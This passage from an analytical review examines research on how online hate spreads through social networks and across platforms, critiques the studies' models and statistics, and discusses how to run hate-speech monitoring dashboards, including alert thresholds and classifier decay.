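| Gab | Repost or quote | 88% | 0.147 |
| Twitter | Retweet or quote | 56% | 0.049 |

The gap is about 20 percentage points on Reddit but only 5 on Twitter. Whether a post was hateful made no significant difference to cascade size on Twitter or Gab, and only a small difference on Reddit. On Twitter and Gab, harmless posts by hateful users tended to set off larger cascades than their hateful posts. If the same is true in Slovenia, the clusters' different habits could explain much of the odds ratio.

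The way Goel and colleagues define a highly hateful user weakens this result. They used three classifiers and counted a post towards the threshold of five if any one of them flagged it. If one harmless post in 200 were wrongly flagged, a person with 1,000 harmless posts would be expected to reach five. People who post that much probably also have a more active audience. The researchers report that hatefulness was almost unrelated to follower count and account age, but do not report the same check for the number of posts.

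Goel and colleagues also looked for echo chambers, groups of users who interact and post on several of the same topics. Cascades started by highly hateful users outside echo chambers were about the same size as those started by less hateful users. On Reddit, 58% of the participants in a cascade came from echo chambers if its author belonged to one, and 40% if not. Goel and colleagues conclude that echo chambers explain the larger cascades of hateful users, partly because cascades started by highly hateful users in echo chambers were not significantly different in size from those started by all highly hateful users. But the full group includes the users in echo chambers, so the sizes would be similar anyway if most highly hateful users were in echo chambers. They acknowledge that their data do not show whether hate creates echo chambers or the reverse.

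### Bots

Automated accounts, or bots, could make hate appear to spread between people when a program is posting it. Uyheng and Carley (2020), in *Bots and online hate during the COVID-19 pandemic*, looked for bots in the American and Philippine tweets that they later used to study clusters. They used a program called BotHunter to estimate the probability that each account was automated, and counted those at 80% or higher as bots. Bots made up 15% of the accounts in the United States and posted 26% of the tweets, compared with 16% of the accounts and 22% of the tweets in the Philippines.

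Bots were not more hateful than people. The correlation between bot scores and hate scores was between −0.04 and 0 in both countries, whether measured by tweet or by user. Among highly hateful American accounts, the ones with the most interactions were human.

Uyheng and Carley nevertheless conclude that bots are linked to more hate in dense communities, and in the United States also in isolated ones. This comes from a regression in which the effect of a cluster's average bot score depends on its density and its E/I index, which is −1 if members interact only with each other. For the United States, the estimated effect on cluster hate is

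−0.103 + 0.065 × density − 0.074 × E/I index

In a cluster with no outside contacts, the estimated effect of bots on hate is positive only if the density is above 0.45. To reach that density, a cluster of 100 accounts would need more than 2,200 pairs to interact on the same day. For the Philippines, the effect becomes positive at a density of about 0.31, or higher if the cluster has a high Cheeger constant. Such densities are realistic only for very small clusters. In most larger clusters, more bots are associated with slightly less hate in the estimates.

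Later work suggests that the link between bots and network density depends on the event. Uyheng's *The Role of Narratives and Networks in the Spread of Online Hate* summarises a 2023 study with Carley of Philippine tweets from the start of the pandemic and from a national election. Bots tended to be in the sparser communities in the pandemic tweets, but in the election tweets their presence went with denser and more hierarchical hate networks. In both periods, the hate that bots posted was mostly about politics and religion, while people were more likely to post the anti-Chinese hate of the pandemic. An operator has little reason to use bot scores as a sign of hate, but should still remove bots before testing for contagion between people.

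### Whether hateful accounts are isolated

The studies' findings differ on how hateful accounts fit into the wider network. He and colleagues compared their follow graph with 100 versions that had shuffled edges but the same number of edges per account.

| Link | Frequency relative to the shuffled graphs |
|---|---|
| Counterspeakers with other counterspeakers | 6.92 |
| Hateful users following counterspeakers | 4.45 |
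| Hateful users with other hateful users | 2.42 |
| Counterspeakers following hateful users | 1.62 |

Hateful users were linked to counterspeakers more than chance would predict, and by a wider margin than they were linked to one another. By contrast, the left-leaning and right-leaning clusters in Slovenia were almost separate, and Uyheng and Carley found more hate in isolated clusters.

The contrast with Slovenia probably arises largely because people follow opponents more readily than they retweet them. Goel and colleagues' results also suggest that the type of edge matters. On Reddit, where edges were replies, echo chambers often mixed hateful and other users, while on Gab, where edges were reposts, they were almost uniform. But the platforms also differ in their users and moderation, and echo chambers on Twitter were sometimes mixed too, even though its edges were also reshares.

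Follows and reshares sometimes give similar results. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) compares homophily among followers and among the users who reshared a post in three cascades. The two values differed by at most 0.004 for users' stance and 0.062 for their community. In one cascade, homophily by toxicity differed by 0.056, which was clearly more than expected by chance.

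The type of edge also doesn't explain why Uyheng and Carley's own results changed. In their 2023 study, Philippine hate networks tried to enter mainstream discussion, which Uyheng describes as "in stark contrast" to the earlier finding that hate networks were isolated. Uyheng suggests that hateful groups want to influence the wider public during acute events. But the earlier data also came from the first months of the pandemic, so the event alone cannot explain the change.

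Part of the disagreement may be only apparent. He and colleagues' baseline includes everyone who tweeted in English about COVID-19, many of whom never discussed China or racism. Hateful users and counterspeakers discussed both, so they would probably follow one another more than chance predicts even if they rarely interacted. The multiples are also relative to small baselines. If shuffled edges reached each group in proportion to its size, about 7% of a hateful user's contacts in the dataset would be hateful, 12% would be counterspeakers and 80% would be neutral.

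In Uyheng and Carley's study, isolation describes whole clusters. Replies count as edges, so a cluster with few outside contacts can still contain both a hateful user and the people arguing with them. The finding is therefore compatible with many links between hateful users and counterspeakers.

To test whether the type of edge explains the disagreement, researchers could build separate graphs of follows, replies and retweets for the same accounts over the same weeks. They would then recalculate the four multiples for each graph, using only accounts that discuss the same topics as the baseline. The type of edge would explain the disagreement if hateful users and counterspeakers were linked more than expected by follows and replies but less than expected by retweets. None of these studies made that comparison, so an operator who finds an isolated hateful cluster in a retweet graph should check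 the replies before concluding that its members never hear from opponents.

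## Tracing hate across platforms

Graphs of hyperlinks between groups can show hate moving to another platform, which graphs of retweets, replies or follows cannot. Each link that someone posts in a group becomes an edge from that group to the group or account it leads to. Velásquez, Leahy and colleagues (2021) mapped six platforms this way in *Online hate network spreads malicious COVID-19 content*.

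### The six-platform map

Facebook, Instagram and the Russian network VKontakte enforce rules against hate speech to varying degrees, while Gab, Telegram and 4chan moderate much less. Velásquez and colleagues recorded every group or account that hateful groups on these six platforms linked to between 1 June 2019 and 23 March 2020. The 1,245 hateful groups published 29.77 million posts, which contained more than 12,100 links to 5,397 accounts.

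A single connected component, a set of nodes joined by chains of edges, contained 341 of the hateful groups (27.4%). The other 904 had no recorded connection to it, which weakens the conclusion that hyperlinks let malicious content cross the whole network. The true share could be higher, because the software probably missed some connections. *Hate multiverse spreads malicious COVID-19 content online beyond individual platform control* (Velásquez, Leahy and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the software agreed with a manual list of links about 90% of the time. The share could also be lower, because a search that follows links misses groups that nobody links to. Horta Ribeiro (2020), in *Comments on "Hidden Resilience and Adaptive Dynamics of the Global Online Hate Ecology"*, raised this objection to an earlier map by the same team.

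Just over half of the links between hateful groups on different platforms went from VKontakte to Telegram (40.83%) or from Gab to 4chan (10.90%). Only VKontakte and Telegram had links to all the other platforms. Facebook automatically blocks posts that link to 4chan, but a Facebook user can link to a VKontakte group that links to 4chan. Someone who monitors only Facebook would see the link to VKontakte but not the one from there to 4chan.

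The percentages count links, not the people who clicked on them. They may also be out of date, and the restrictions on platform data would make the Facebook part hard to rebuild. The same laboratory now collects such links continuously from about 30 platforms, according to *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025).

### What a chain of links can show

The 2020 version gives an example of a path that malicious content could take across five of the platforms.

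| From | To | Date of link |
|---|---|---|
| Right Wing (VKontakte) | Politically Incorrect (4chan) | 9 October 2019 |
| Politically Incorrect (4chan) | #BritFam (Gab) | 4 August 2019 |
| #BritFam (Gab) | True British Patriots (Gab) | 28 November 2019 |
| True British Patriots (Gab) | Deutsch (Gab) | 22 September 2019 |
| Deutsch (Gab) | Pegida das Original (Telegram) | 7 December 2019 |
| Pegida das Original (Telegram) | Pegida DE (Facebook) | 13 August 2019 |

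The dates are out of order, so a post that reached 4chan through the October link could have continued to Gab only if someone there remembered or found a link from August. 4chan deletes old threads, and the researchers took that link from an archive. The last link is from 7 December 2019, before most people had heard of the virus, so the chain shows a possible route but no COVID-19 content moving along it. To trace actual movement, an operator should look for the same image, wording or web address on a second platform after a link to that platform appeared.

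The direction of the links matters too. Velásquez and colleagues conclude that even a parent who wants to learn about the virus could reach extreme hate by following just a few links. However, their map records only links posted in hateful groups. If a hateful group links to a parents' page, its members learn about the page, but the parents see nothing unless those members post there.

The same problem affects Sear and Johnson's larger map of 26 platforms in *Unprecedented reach and rich online journeys drive hate and extremism globally* (2023). They found 1,592 hateful groups that had posted about 4 million links to 490,643 mainstream groups, and concluded that hate is directly linked to more than a billion people. They left out links posted in the mainstream groups. They also estimated that the hateful groups have 50 million members by multiplying the number of groups by their average size,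 so someone who joined ten groups may be counted ten times.

Velásquez and colleagues also plotted how much malicious COVID-19 content appeared on each platform over time, and took the plots as evidence of how quickly it spread between them. Users reacting to the same news could produce a similar pattern. Zahrah, Nurse and Goldsmith (2024), in *Unmasking hate in the pandemic*, compared pandemic posts from white-supremacist Twitter accounts, a pro-Trump subreddit, 4chan's Politically Incorrect board and the forum Stormfront. Posting peaked on all four around March 2020, when lockdowns began in much of the world. Users on all four blamed China, but those on Stormfront wrote much more about white identity and antisemitic conspiracies. Zahrah and colleagues did not trace links between the platforms, so their results do not rule out spread from one to another.

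### Topics in one Gab group

Velásquez and colleagues studied what the groups discussed using topic modelling, which finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same posts. They calculated a coherence score between 0 and 1 that rises when the main words of a topic often appear together. Between two consecutive three-week periods, discussion in one Gab group shifted from many loosely defined topics to a few coherent ones about COVID-19.

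The researchers conclude that discussion in the online hate community coalesced around the virus. But their example is a Gab group called "Chinese Coronavirus", which its founders created in early 2020 to discuss the pandemic. Its members would be expected to focus on it, so the example is poor evidence about groups founded for other reasons.

### Labelling a group from twenty posts

Velásquez and colleagues called a group hateful if at least two of its 20 most recent posts at the time of labelling contained hate. The 2020 version counts support for fascist ideologies as hate, while the 2021 version requires hatred, hostility or violence towards members of a group such as a race or religion. Anyone building a monitor with this rule has to choose between the two definitions.

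Sear and Johnson had experts apply the rule. If a classifier did it instead, and wrongly flagged each harmless post with probability *p*, the chance of mislabelling a harmless group would be

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ − 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no wrong flags and of exactly one.

| False positive rate per post | Harmless groups labelled hateful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% |
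| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 61% |

Even the lowest false positive rate would mislabel many harmless groups in a large search. If all of Sear and Johnson's 490,643 mainstream groups were harmless, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would label about 8,300 of them hateful, five times the number of hateful groups in the map.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they are likely to be concentrated in certain groups. Suppose the error rate is 1% in 90% of harmless groups and 41% in the other 10%, whose members reclaim slurs or quote hate to condemn it. The average is still 5%. The rule would mislabel fewer harmless groups overall, about 11.5%, but these would include nearly all of that 10%.

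The rule is also unreliable even when people apply it without mistakes. The first column of the table can also be read as the true share of hateful posts in a group. A group would get the label 61% of the time if one in ten of its posts were hateful, and 26% of the time if one in 20 were. The operator could instead require two hateful posts in each of two samples taken in different months. With a 5% false positive rate, this would cut the share of harmless groups that are mislabelled from 26% to 7%, but it would also cut the share of groups found among those where a tenth of posts are hateful from 61% to 37%. Having a person read the flagged posts would remove most false labels without missing more of these groups.

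### Why a ban may only lengthen the path

When Facebook blocks links to 4chan, users can still get there from Facebook through two links instead of one. *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology* (Johnson, Leahy et al., 2019) describes how Ku Klux Klan groups returned to Facebook by a more complicated route. Facebook had banned the Klan, but nearly 60 Klan groups remained on VKontakte. After the Ukrainian government banned VKontakte, Klan groups reappeared on Facebook with the name written in Cyrillic, which English-language detection software was less likely to catch.

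Johnson and colleagues also built a model in which removing links makes matters worse. Hateful groups on one platform form a ring, and each passes content to the next. Some also link to a better-policed platform, through which content can take a shortcut to another part of the ring. The shortcut counts as one step plus a penalty for the risk that moderators notice. The table applies their formula to an invented ring of 100 groups and gives the average number of steps between two groups.

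| Groups with a link to the other platform | Cost equals the number of links | Cost is always 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 | 21 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 14 | 23 | 27 |
| 5 | 31 | 38 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

Johnson and colleagues assume that more links attract more attention from moderators. Under that assumption, reducing the number of links from 40 to 14 shortens the average path from 34 steps to 23, so hate spreads faster on the first platform. If moderators' attention doesn't depend on the number of links, every removal lengthens the path. The warning that removing links can speed the spread of hate therefore depends on how moderators respond to the number of links, which nobody measured.

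Horta Ribeiro, then a doctoral student studying content moderation, doubted this assumption and pointed out that social networks rarely form rings. Horta Ribeiro also objected that the team justified each policy proposal with a different model, and argued that such advice needs observational studies, natural experiments and, where possible, randomised trials. Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, was more positive in Scientific American's *Researchers Model Online Hate Networks in Effort to Battle Them*. Benesch credited the researchers with examining the effects of deletion, since people often assume without evidence that it works best, but questioned their idea of artificial anti-hate accounts.

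In the 2021 article, Velásquez and colleagues propose making it harder for malicious content to pass through a platform. Two platforms would estimate how many indirect connections exist between them. Each would then allocate its moderators' time to catch a chosen share of the malicious content passing through. Spreaders would have to take longer routes, which would give moderators more time to find the content and delay time-sensitive material such as a live video of an attack. The platforms would not have to exchange sensitive data or cooperate with unmoderated sites. Velásquez and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations, but not against a platform that had tried this.

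They also suggest limiting the pool of potential supporters, for example by capping the size of groups. In their formula, support starts to grow at time *N*/(2*F*) and then approaches *N*, where *N* is the size of the pool and *F* depends on how varied its members are. Support in a smaller pool therefore starts growing earlier but levels off at a lower number. If *F* is 0.5, halving the pool from 1,000 to 500 moves the start from time 1,000 to time 500. By time 1,000, the smaller pool has about 400 supporters and the larger one has none.

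### A model in which spreading stops and returns

The newest model from this line of work, by Xu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *How hate spreads online and why it returns*, includes ordinary groups as well as hateful ones. Neil Johnson, who led the 2019 study, is one of its four authors. They use "cluster" for a set of groups connected by links, and their simulation works as follows:

1. It picks one of 10,000 groups at random. With a small probability, moderators break up that group's cluster and all its links disappear.
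2. If the cluster survives, the simulation picks a second group. The two clusters may merge, but this is less likely if one of the chosen groups is hateful and the other is ordinary.
3. Once the cluster sizes have settled, one hateful group receives a new piece of content. In each round, every group that has the content may pass it to each other group in its cluster, and may then stop sharing it. Clusters keep merging and breaking up between rounds.

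The content can spread widely if its reproduction number is above 1. In the simpler of the two approximations that Xu and colleagues derive, this number is roughly

κ = (*v*_c/*v*_f) × (β/γ) × (*a*² + *b*² + 2*Fab*)

Here *v*_c is the probability that clusters merge, *v*_f the probability that one breaks up, β the probability of passing the content on and γ the probability of dropping it. The shares of hateful and ordinary groups are *a* and *b*. *F* compares links between the two kinds of group with links within each kind, and has nothing to do with the *F* in the 2021 formula. In one of their examples, *v*_c is 0.32, *v*_f 0.025, β 0.005, γ 0.05 and *F* 0.2, which gives these values:

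| Share of groups that are hateful | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.77 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 1.10 |

When 90% of groups are hateful, two randomly chosen groups are of different kinds (one hateful, one ordinary) only 18% of the time, so clusters merge easily and grow large. At 50%, the two differ half the time, and many mergers fail. At 10%, most groups are ordinary and merge with one another into large clusters, and hateful content spreads through these clusters once a hateful group joins them. Spreading stops when the share of hateful groups falls below about 84% and returns below about 16%. The team's simulations also show that spreading stops and returns as the share changes.

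Xu and colleagues conclude that banning more and more hateful groups can work at first and then backfire. But their model fixes the total number of groups, so each hateful group that disappears becomes an ordinary one, whereas a real ban removes the group. Starting with 9,000 hateful and 1,000 ordinary groups, moderators would have to ban about 98% of the hateful ones before their share fell to 16%. If the formula still held, content could then spread again, but only to about 1,200 groups instead of 10,000.

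The return of spreading also requires ordinary groups to accept hateful content as readily as hateful groups do. If they were half as likely to accept it, the reproduction number with 10% hateful groups would be about 0.6, and spreading would not return. Xu and colleagues examine such resistance, which they call "digital vaccination". It could come from posting counter-messages in ordinary groups beforehand. They warn that protecting one kind of group may shift the harmful content to others.

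Ordinary groups must also link to one another as often as hateful groups do. In a second version of the model, ordinary groups form fewer links of every kind, and reducing the number of hateful groups typically does not cause spreading to resume. The team's maps leave out links posted in ordinary groups, so they cannot be used to determine which version is closer to reality.

Xu and colleagues lay example curves over the 2020 measurements of COVID-19 hate on different platforms, rather than fitting the model to the data. The curves have the same general shape as the measurements, but they come from a version of the model with no difference between hateful and ordinary groups, in which the share of hateful groups has no effect and spreading cannot stop and return. The parameter values, which the team had already used in the 2020 version of the map, imply a reproduction number of 95 or 190,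 far above the threshold of 1. The headline of George Washington University's press release about the model, *GW Study Shows Why Online Hate Crackdowns Can Backfire* (2026), is much stronger than this evidence supports.

### Activity on other platforms after real bans

Data on actual bans partly test the idea that hate simply moves to other platforms. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in related communities on Voat, a less moderated alternative to Reddit, in the 90 days before and after Reddit closed a group.

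| Banned Reddit group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate (2015) | 180 | 46,750 |
| GreatAwakening (2018) | 3,727 | 36,051 |
| CringeAnarchy (2019) | 369 | 2,048 |

These increases are consistent with people moving to Voat, but Ahmed did not match accounts between the platforms. Activity around CringeAnarchy had also begun to rise just before the ban. Talk about moving was a poor measure of movement. After the FatPeopleHate ban, such talk fell from 3.8% to 0.6% of the Voat activity, while total activity grew 260-fold. A strict keyword search for it found only 13% of the relevant posts, and only 20% of the posts it flagged were relevant. A monitor that uses keywords to detect migration would therefore probably mislead its users.

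The bans seem to have helped on Reddit. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) found that affected users' comments in other subreddits contained 20% fewer instances of hate speech, and found no sign that people had recreated the banned groups elsewhere on Reddit. Neither study measured the total amount of hate across platforms, which the models are meant to predict. To test the 2026 model, researchers would need to follow a wave of bans on several platforms at once, record the links among ordinary groups as well as hateful ones, and check whether new hateful content reached more groups after the last bans than after the first.

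## Running a continuous monitoring platform

A monitoring platform repeats some of a study's steps every hour or every day, with no end date, so people have to check its alerts and update it. The UN Office of the Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide (UNOSAPG) has published a worked procedure for UN staff and their partners, *A Comprehensive Methodology for Monitoring Social Media* (2024). Its four steps are planning, data gathering, classification and deployment.

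In the planning step, UNOSAPG asks teams to decide how they could respond to hate speech before choosing any technology. A team that wants political leaders to condemn hate speech can use a broad definition. A team that asks platforms to delete posts should look only for incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which international law prohibits.

### Four platforms and their users

HateLab developed its dashboard at Cardiff University and tested it with the Welsh Government, the LGBT charity Galop and a police hub for online hate crime. The police hub integrated the dashboard in 2019, according to Cardiff University's *HateLab*, a case study written for a national assessment of research. In it, the hub's director, Paul Giannasi, credits the dashboard with showing how groups and individuals used the coronavirus outbreak to stir up hatred. The case study was written to show that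 the research had been useful, and it gives no figures from that period.

The dashboard is now called HERO (Harms Evaluation & Response Observatory). According to *Tracking hate on social media* by UKRI, the public body that funded much of the research, a spin-out company called Nisien.ai has sold HERO since 2023, and the police hub was still using it after that. A newer UKRI page, *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle online hate*, reports that the company received new investment in March 2025 and has grown to 19 employees. Its customers now include sports bodies such as the Football Association of Wales, which used HERO to protect players during the Women's Euro 2025.

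The European Observatory of Online Hate covers more languages and platforms than the other three. According to its *FAQ*, the European Commission supports it under a 2023 funding call, and it processes data for clients such as law enforcement agencies.

Contro l'Odio ("against hate") mapped hate against migrants, Muslims and Roma on Italian Twitter. Two universities built it with civil society organisations, and Capozzi, Lai and colleagues describe it in *Contro L'Odio*. Anyone could explore its maps, and a team of 20 educators used them in 150 workshops, mostly for high school students. Hatemeter monitored anti-Muslim hate and suggested replies to it. According to Toulouse Capitole University's *HATEMETER* (2020), about 200 staff and volunteers from three NGOs tried Hatemeter in Italy, France and the United Kingdom.

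| | HateLab, now HERO | European Observatory | Contro l'Odio | Hatemeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Police, Welsh Government, charities, now also companies | Clients such as law enforcement agencies | Public, schools, civil society groups | NGOs |
| Sources | Twitter, Reddit, 4chan, Telegram | Ten platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and Gab | Twitter | Internet and social media |
| Languages | Not stated | 24 EU languages, Arabic, Russian | Italian | Not stated |
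| Scoring | Machine learning | Word list | Machine learning | Machine learning |
| Accuracy | No figures given | No figures given | Precision 0.70 and recall 0.67 for hate, later lower | No figures given |
| Network analysis | None described | None described | Prototype that checks a user's contacts | None described |
| Use in the pandemic | Yes, by the police hub | None described | Collected tweets until at least June 2020 | None described |
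| Latest status reported | Growing company in 2025 | Funded under a 2023 call | Successor project funded for 2020–22 | Final version in December 2019 |

Most of these platforms therefore count posts and do not analyse networks. According to Twitter's *HateLab*, the dashboard displays aggregate data on the volume of hate speech, along with topics, hashtags and broad audience groups. None of this requires a graph, although Cardiff University writes that the dashboard helps police understand how hate propagates. A monitor of this kind would show no change in the earlier example of eight accounts, where the number of hateful posts stayed at four while all four moved into one cluster.

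HateChecker, part of Contro l'Odio, is the tool that does use a network. A user enters a Twitter name, and the program scores that account's tweets. It labels the account a hater if the number of hateful tweets exceeds a set limit, then repeats the process for everyone the account follows or is followed by. It also reports the percentage of haters among these contacts. HateChecker doesn't look for clusters or use the contacts to change the account's own score. In 2020 it was still a prototype, and Capozzi and colleagues had not yet worked out how to set the limit.

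### Collection

Contro l'Odio collected about 800,000 Italian tweets a day by filtering Twitter's live feed for tweets that contained any vowel. It then kept the roughly 17,000 that contained words referring to migrants, Roma or religious minorities. The European Observatory also searches for neutral words, such as "jew", "jews" and "jewish" in all EU languages for its antisemitism channel. Searching for neutral words avoids the inflated hate rates that come from searching for slurs, but it also brings in irrelevant posts. For example, the Italian word *nomadi* (nomads) is also the name of a pop band. Human annotators judged 4.5% of Contro l'Odio's tweets to be off topic.

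A fixed list of targets is a bigger problem, because a crisis can make a new group a target. The European Observatory has channels for sexism and for hate against Roma, Jews, Muslims, refugees and migrants, and LGBTQ+ people, but none for hate against people of Asian descent. Contro l'Odio was running in early 2020, but its keywords would probably have missed most abuse of Chinese people. The words most typical of its hateful tweets in the first half of that year were still about boats, landings and deportation. An operator can reduce this risk by also scoring a small random sample of all posts and checking which groups the hateful ones attack.

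UNOSAPG recommends two filters suited to a platform that only counts posts. Nearly every programme sets a minimum level of engagement, such as likes or shares, because most posts get almost none. Many also focus on influential accounts. In one of UNOSAPG's invented examples, a team at UN headquarters monitors 17 countries by collecting posts from influential accounts, along with anonymised comments and replies.

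Both filters make it harder to detect hateful communities as they form. Uyheng and Carley found more hate in small, isolated clusters, whose posts may never reach the minimum engagement. In Costa Rica, a UN programme found that most people who spread hate were ordinary individuals, not organised groups. The team also can't build a graph from anonymised replies unless each person keeps the same code throughout.

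### Scoring

The European Observatory gives each post a toxicity score from 0 to 1, using a list of hateful and otherwise problematic words and phrases. At least two native speakers rated each entry on the list.

| Score | Band |
|---|---|
| 0 | Safe |
| Up to 0.2 | Low |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Medium |
| 0.8 to 1 | High |

An operator can trace every score to particular words, but the score measures more than hate speech because the list also includes words about conspiracies and political ideology and the names of all weapons. A news report about a rifle might therefore not count as safe. Like any keyword list, this one may also miss new coded insults.

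Contro l'Odio uses a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary best separating hateful from harmless examples. The team trained it on about 11,000 labelled tweets, using only the words in each tweet. HateLab's founders have worked on classifiers for years, and in *Us and them*, Burnap and Williams (2016) set out to identify hate on Twitter against several protected characteristics. According to Twitter, their lab won an international hate speech detection competition in 2019. The competition compared methods on its own data, so the win does not establish how many of the dashboard's flags are wrong.

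UNOSAPG advises each programme to train its own classifier with several thousand recent examples, using a separate set for each language. The classifier should produce a probability for each post, and the team should test it on labelled posts not used in training. In September 2024, UNOSAPG also urged caution about general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Language models have improved greatly since then, so an operator should test a current model on the same labelled posts before ruling it out.

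### Aggregation

A platform then adds up the scores by hour or day, target and place. The number of hateful posts and their share of all posts can show very different trends. Contro l'Odio recorded 1,619 tweets about Roma on 3 June 2019 and classified 13% of them as hateful. Two days later, after clashes on the outskirts of Rome, it recorded 14,778 and classified 23% as hateful. The number of hateful tweets rose about sixteenfold, from 210 to 3,400, while the share less than doubled. A dashboard should show both, because the number is a better measure of how much abuse Roma could have seen and the share is a better measure of how hostile the conversation was.

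The share of posts that are hateful is an unreliable measure when there are few posts. Contro l'Odio had one map that coloured each region by its share of hateful tweets. A second map also drew each region as a circle sized by its total number of tweets, so users could see when a high share might be based on only a few tweets.

Comparing platforms or languages is riskier still. *Hate of the Nation*, a report for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, combined many classifiers into one and warned readers not to compare the platforms it studied because they were so different. The European Observatory warns that its English data are more varied than its data in other languages, and that its tools are weaker for less widely spoken languages. A country could therefore appear more tolerant because the word list for its language is shorter.

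Finding no hate speech can also be useful. In 2022 the Welsh Government worried that far-right groups would exploit the arrival of Ukrainian refugees, especially after someone tore down Ukrainian flags in a Welsh village. Its searches with HateLab found no hate speech, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Using AI to tackle online hate crime*. Such a result could mean that the searches missed coded language, which Welsh officials describe as increasingly common. But the officials had good reason to believe this result because many other sources reported goodwill towards Ukrainians.

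### Alerts

UNOSAPG suggests three kinds of event that could set off an alert:

- a hateful post by a prominent person, such as a political or religious leader
- a hateful post with very high engagement
- a sudden rise in hate speech, either overall or against one group or in one area

A sudden rise in hate speech can be judged only against a normal level, or baseline. UNOSAPG recommends collecting data from calmer times and places to set this baseline. It also warns that overly frequent alerts can cause "alert fatigue", but does not say how large a rise should trigger an alert.

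A monitor that counts hateful posts against six target groups every hour in each of the EU's 27 countries would make 6 × 27 × 24 = 3,888 checks a day. A common rule is to send an alert when a count is more than three standard deviations above its average. If the counts follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the count in an ordinary hour has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding this level, so the monitor would send about five false alarms a day (3,888 × 0.00135).

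Real posts come in bursts because people repost one another. Suppose each count averages ten posts an hour, but the posts arrive in bundles of one original and four reposts. The standard deviation is then 7.1 and the alert level is 31, so an alert needs at least seven bundles in an hour. If the bundles arrive independently, each count reaches that level by chance in 0.45% of hours, and the monitor sends about 18 false alarms a day across all its counts.

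The mistake is much worse if the operator calculates the standard deviation as though every post were independent instead of measuring it. The calculated value would be only 3.2, the square root of ten, and the monitor would send about 555 false alarms a day. Counting only original posts, or the number of different accounts that post hate, makes the bursts smaller.

Small countries need separate treatment because their counts are low. If the monitor finds one hateful post against a group every 20 hours on average, a single post in an hour puts that hour's count more than three standard deviations above the hourly average. The operator can combine such counts by day or week, or merge similar countries.

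The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the alert level to four standard deviations, or by keeping it at three and waiting for a second hour above it. The table assumes that hourly counts are normally distributed and independent. A wait of one hour means that the first hourly count after the rise triggers the alert.

| Rule | False alarms | Average wait after a rise of 3 standard deviations | Average wait after a rise of 6 standard deviations |
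|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 in one hour | 5 a day | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Above 4 in one hour | 1 every 8 days | 6.3 hours | 1 hour |
| Above 3 in two consecutive hours | 1 every 141 days | 6 hours | 2 hours |

Both remedies delay the warning of a moderate rise by about four hours, but only the rule of two consecutive hours noticeably delays the warning of a large one. Such delays can matter, because Cardiff's researchers found that anti-Muslim hate speech spiked within 24 hours of terror attacks in the UK and then quickly declined.

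Bursts make both remedies less effective. In the example with bundles of five, an alarm level of four standard deviations would still give about four false alarms a day. If half of all random bursts continued into a second hour, waiting for that hour would only reduce the daily false alarms from five to between two and three. It is better to choose a level that ordinary hours rarely exceeded in past data, and to use the two-hour rule only if bursts usually end within an hour.

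Including an earlier wave in the baseline can also hide the next one. Suppose a group receives ten hateful posts on each of 29 days and 300 on the thirtieth. The average is then about 20 and the standard deviation 52, so the alert level is 176 posts. A new wave of 150 posts a day, 15 times the usual number, would not set off an alert. The two peaks in anti-Chinese slurs in early 2020 were 53 days apart, so a monitor with a 60-day baseline would have had this problem in March. The operator can avoid it by leaving confirmed waves out of the baseline or by using the median, which is still ten in this example.

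### Human review

UNOSAPG insists that a person check every post before anyone responds to it. In the Costa Rican programme, commercial tools found posts by keyword and staff then confirmed which were hateful. In one of UNOSAPG's invented examples, a political affairs officer called Chike looks for incitement in three languages but speaks only two. Chike uses machine translation for a first look at posts in the third language and asks a native speaker about any that might be hate speech.

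Chike reviews posts twice a day. If the reviews are 12 hours apart, a post waits six hours on average before anyone reads it, so an hourly alert would have little value unless someone were on call. The operator should decide who will read alerts at night and on weekends before paying for faster software.

Review is hardest during a wave of hateful posts. At 30 seconds per tweet, one person would have needed 28 hours to check the 3,400 tweets about Roma that Contro l'Odio classified as hateful on 5 June 2019. Chike starts with the posts that have the most engagement, which is a sensible way to find the most harmful ones. A random sample of 50 posts, which would take 25 minutes to read, is better for judging whether a rise is real, because the most popular posts may not be typical.

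Several programmes told UNOSAPG that repeated exposure to hate speech had caused their staff serious mental and emotional harm. UNOSAPG recommends supporting staff and limiting their exposure as far as possible. Software can help by recognising exact copies of an image or video that someone has already judged, so that nobody has to see it again.

### Decay and upkeep

A monitor becomes less accurate if nobody maintains it. UNOSAPG recommends updating the keywords, account list and training data weekly, monthly or quarterly, and assigning these tasks to named people during planning. In its example of a team monitoring 17 countries, local experts label new posts every quarter, concentrating on those the classifier labels with low confidence. The experts should also label some random posts, because a classifier may label a new coded insult as harmless with high confidence.

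Capozzi and colleagues measured how quickly their classifiers' performance declined. They labelled 2,000 new tweets for each month from September 2018 to February 2019. Each month they tested the classifiers on the new tweets, then added those tweets to the training data for the next month's test. They compared AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, with a support vector machine that had a list of hateful words as an extra feature.

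| Test month | Precision, support vector machine | Recall, support vector machine | Precision, AlBERTo | Recall, AlBERTo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 0.485 | 0.696 | 0.487 | 0.724 |
| October 2018 | 0.330 | 0.681 | 0.301 | 0.824 |
| November 2018 | 0.326 | 0.564 | 0.268 | 0.809 |
| December 2018 | 0.363 | 0.528 | 0.272 | 0.820 |
| January 2019 | 0.282 | 0.525 | 0.177 | 0.818 |
| February 2019 | 0.245 | 0.529 | 0.157 | 0.836 |

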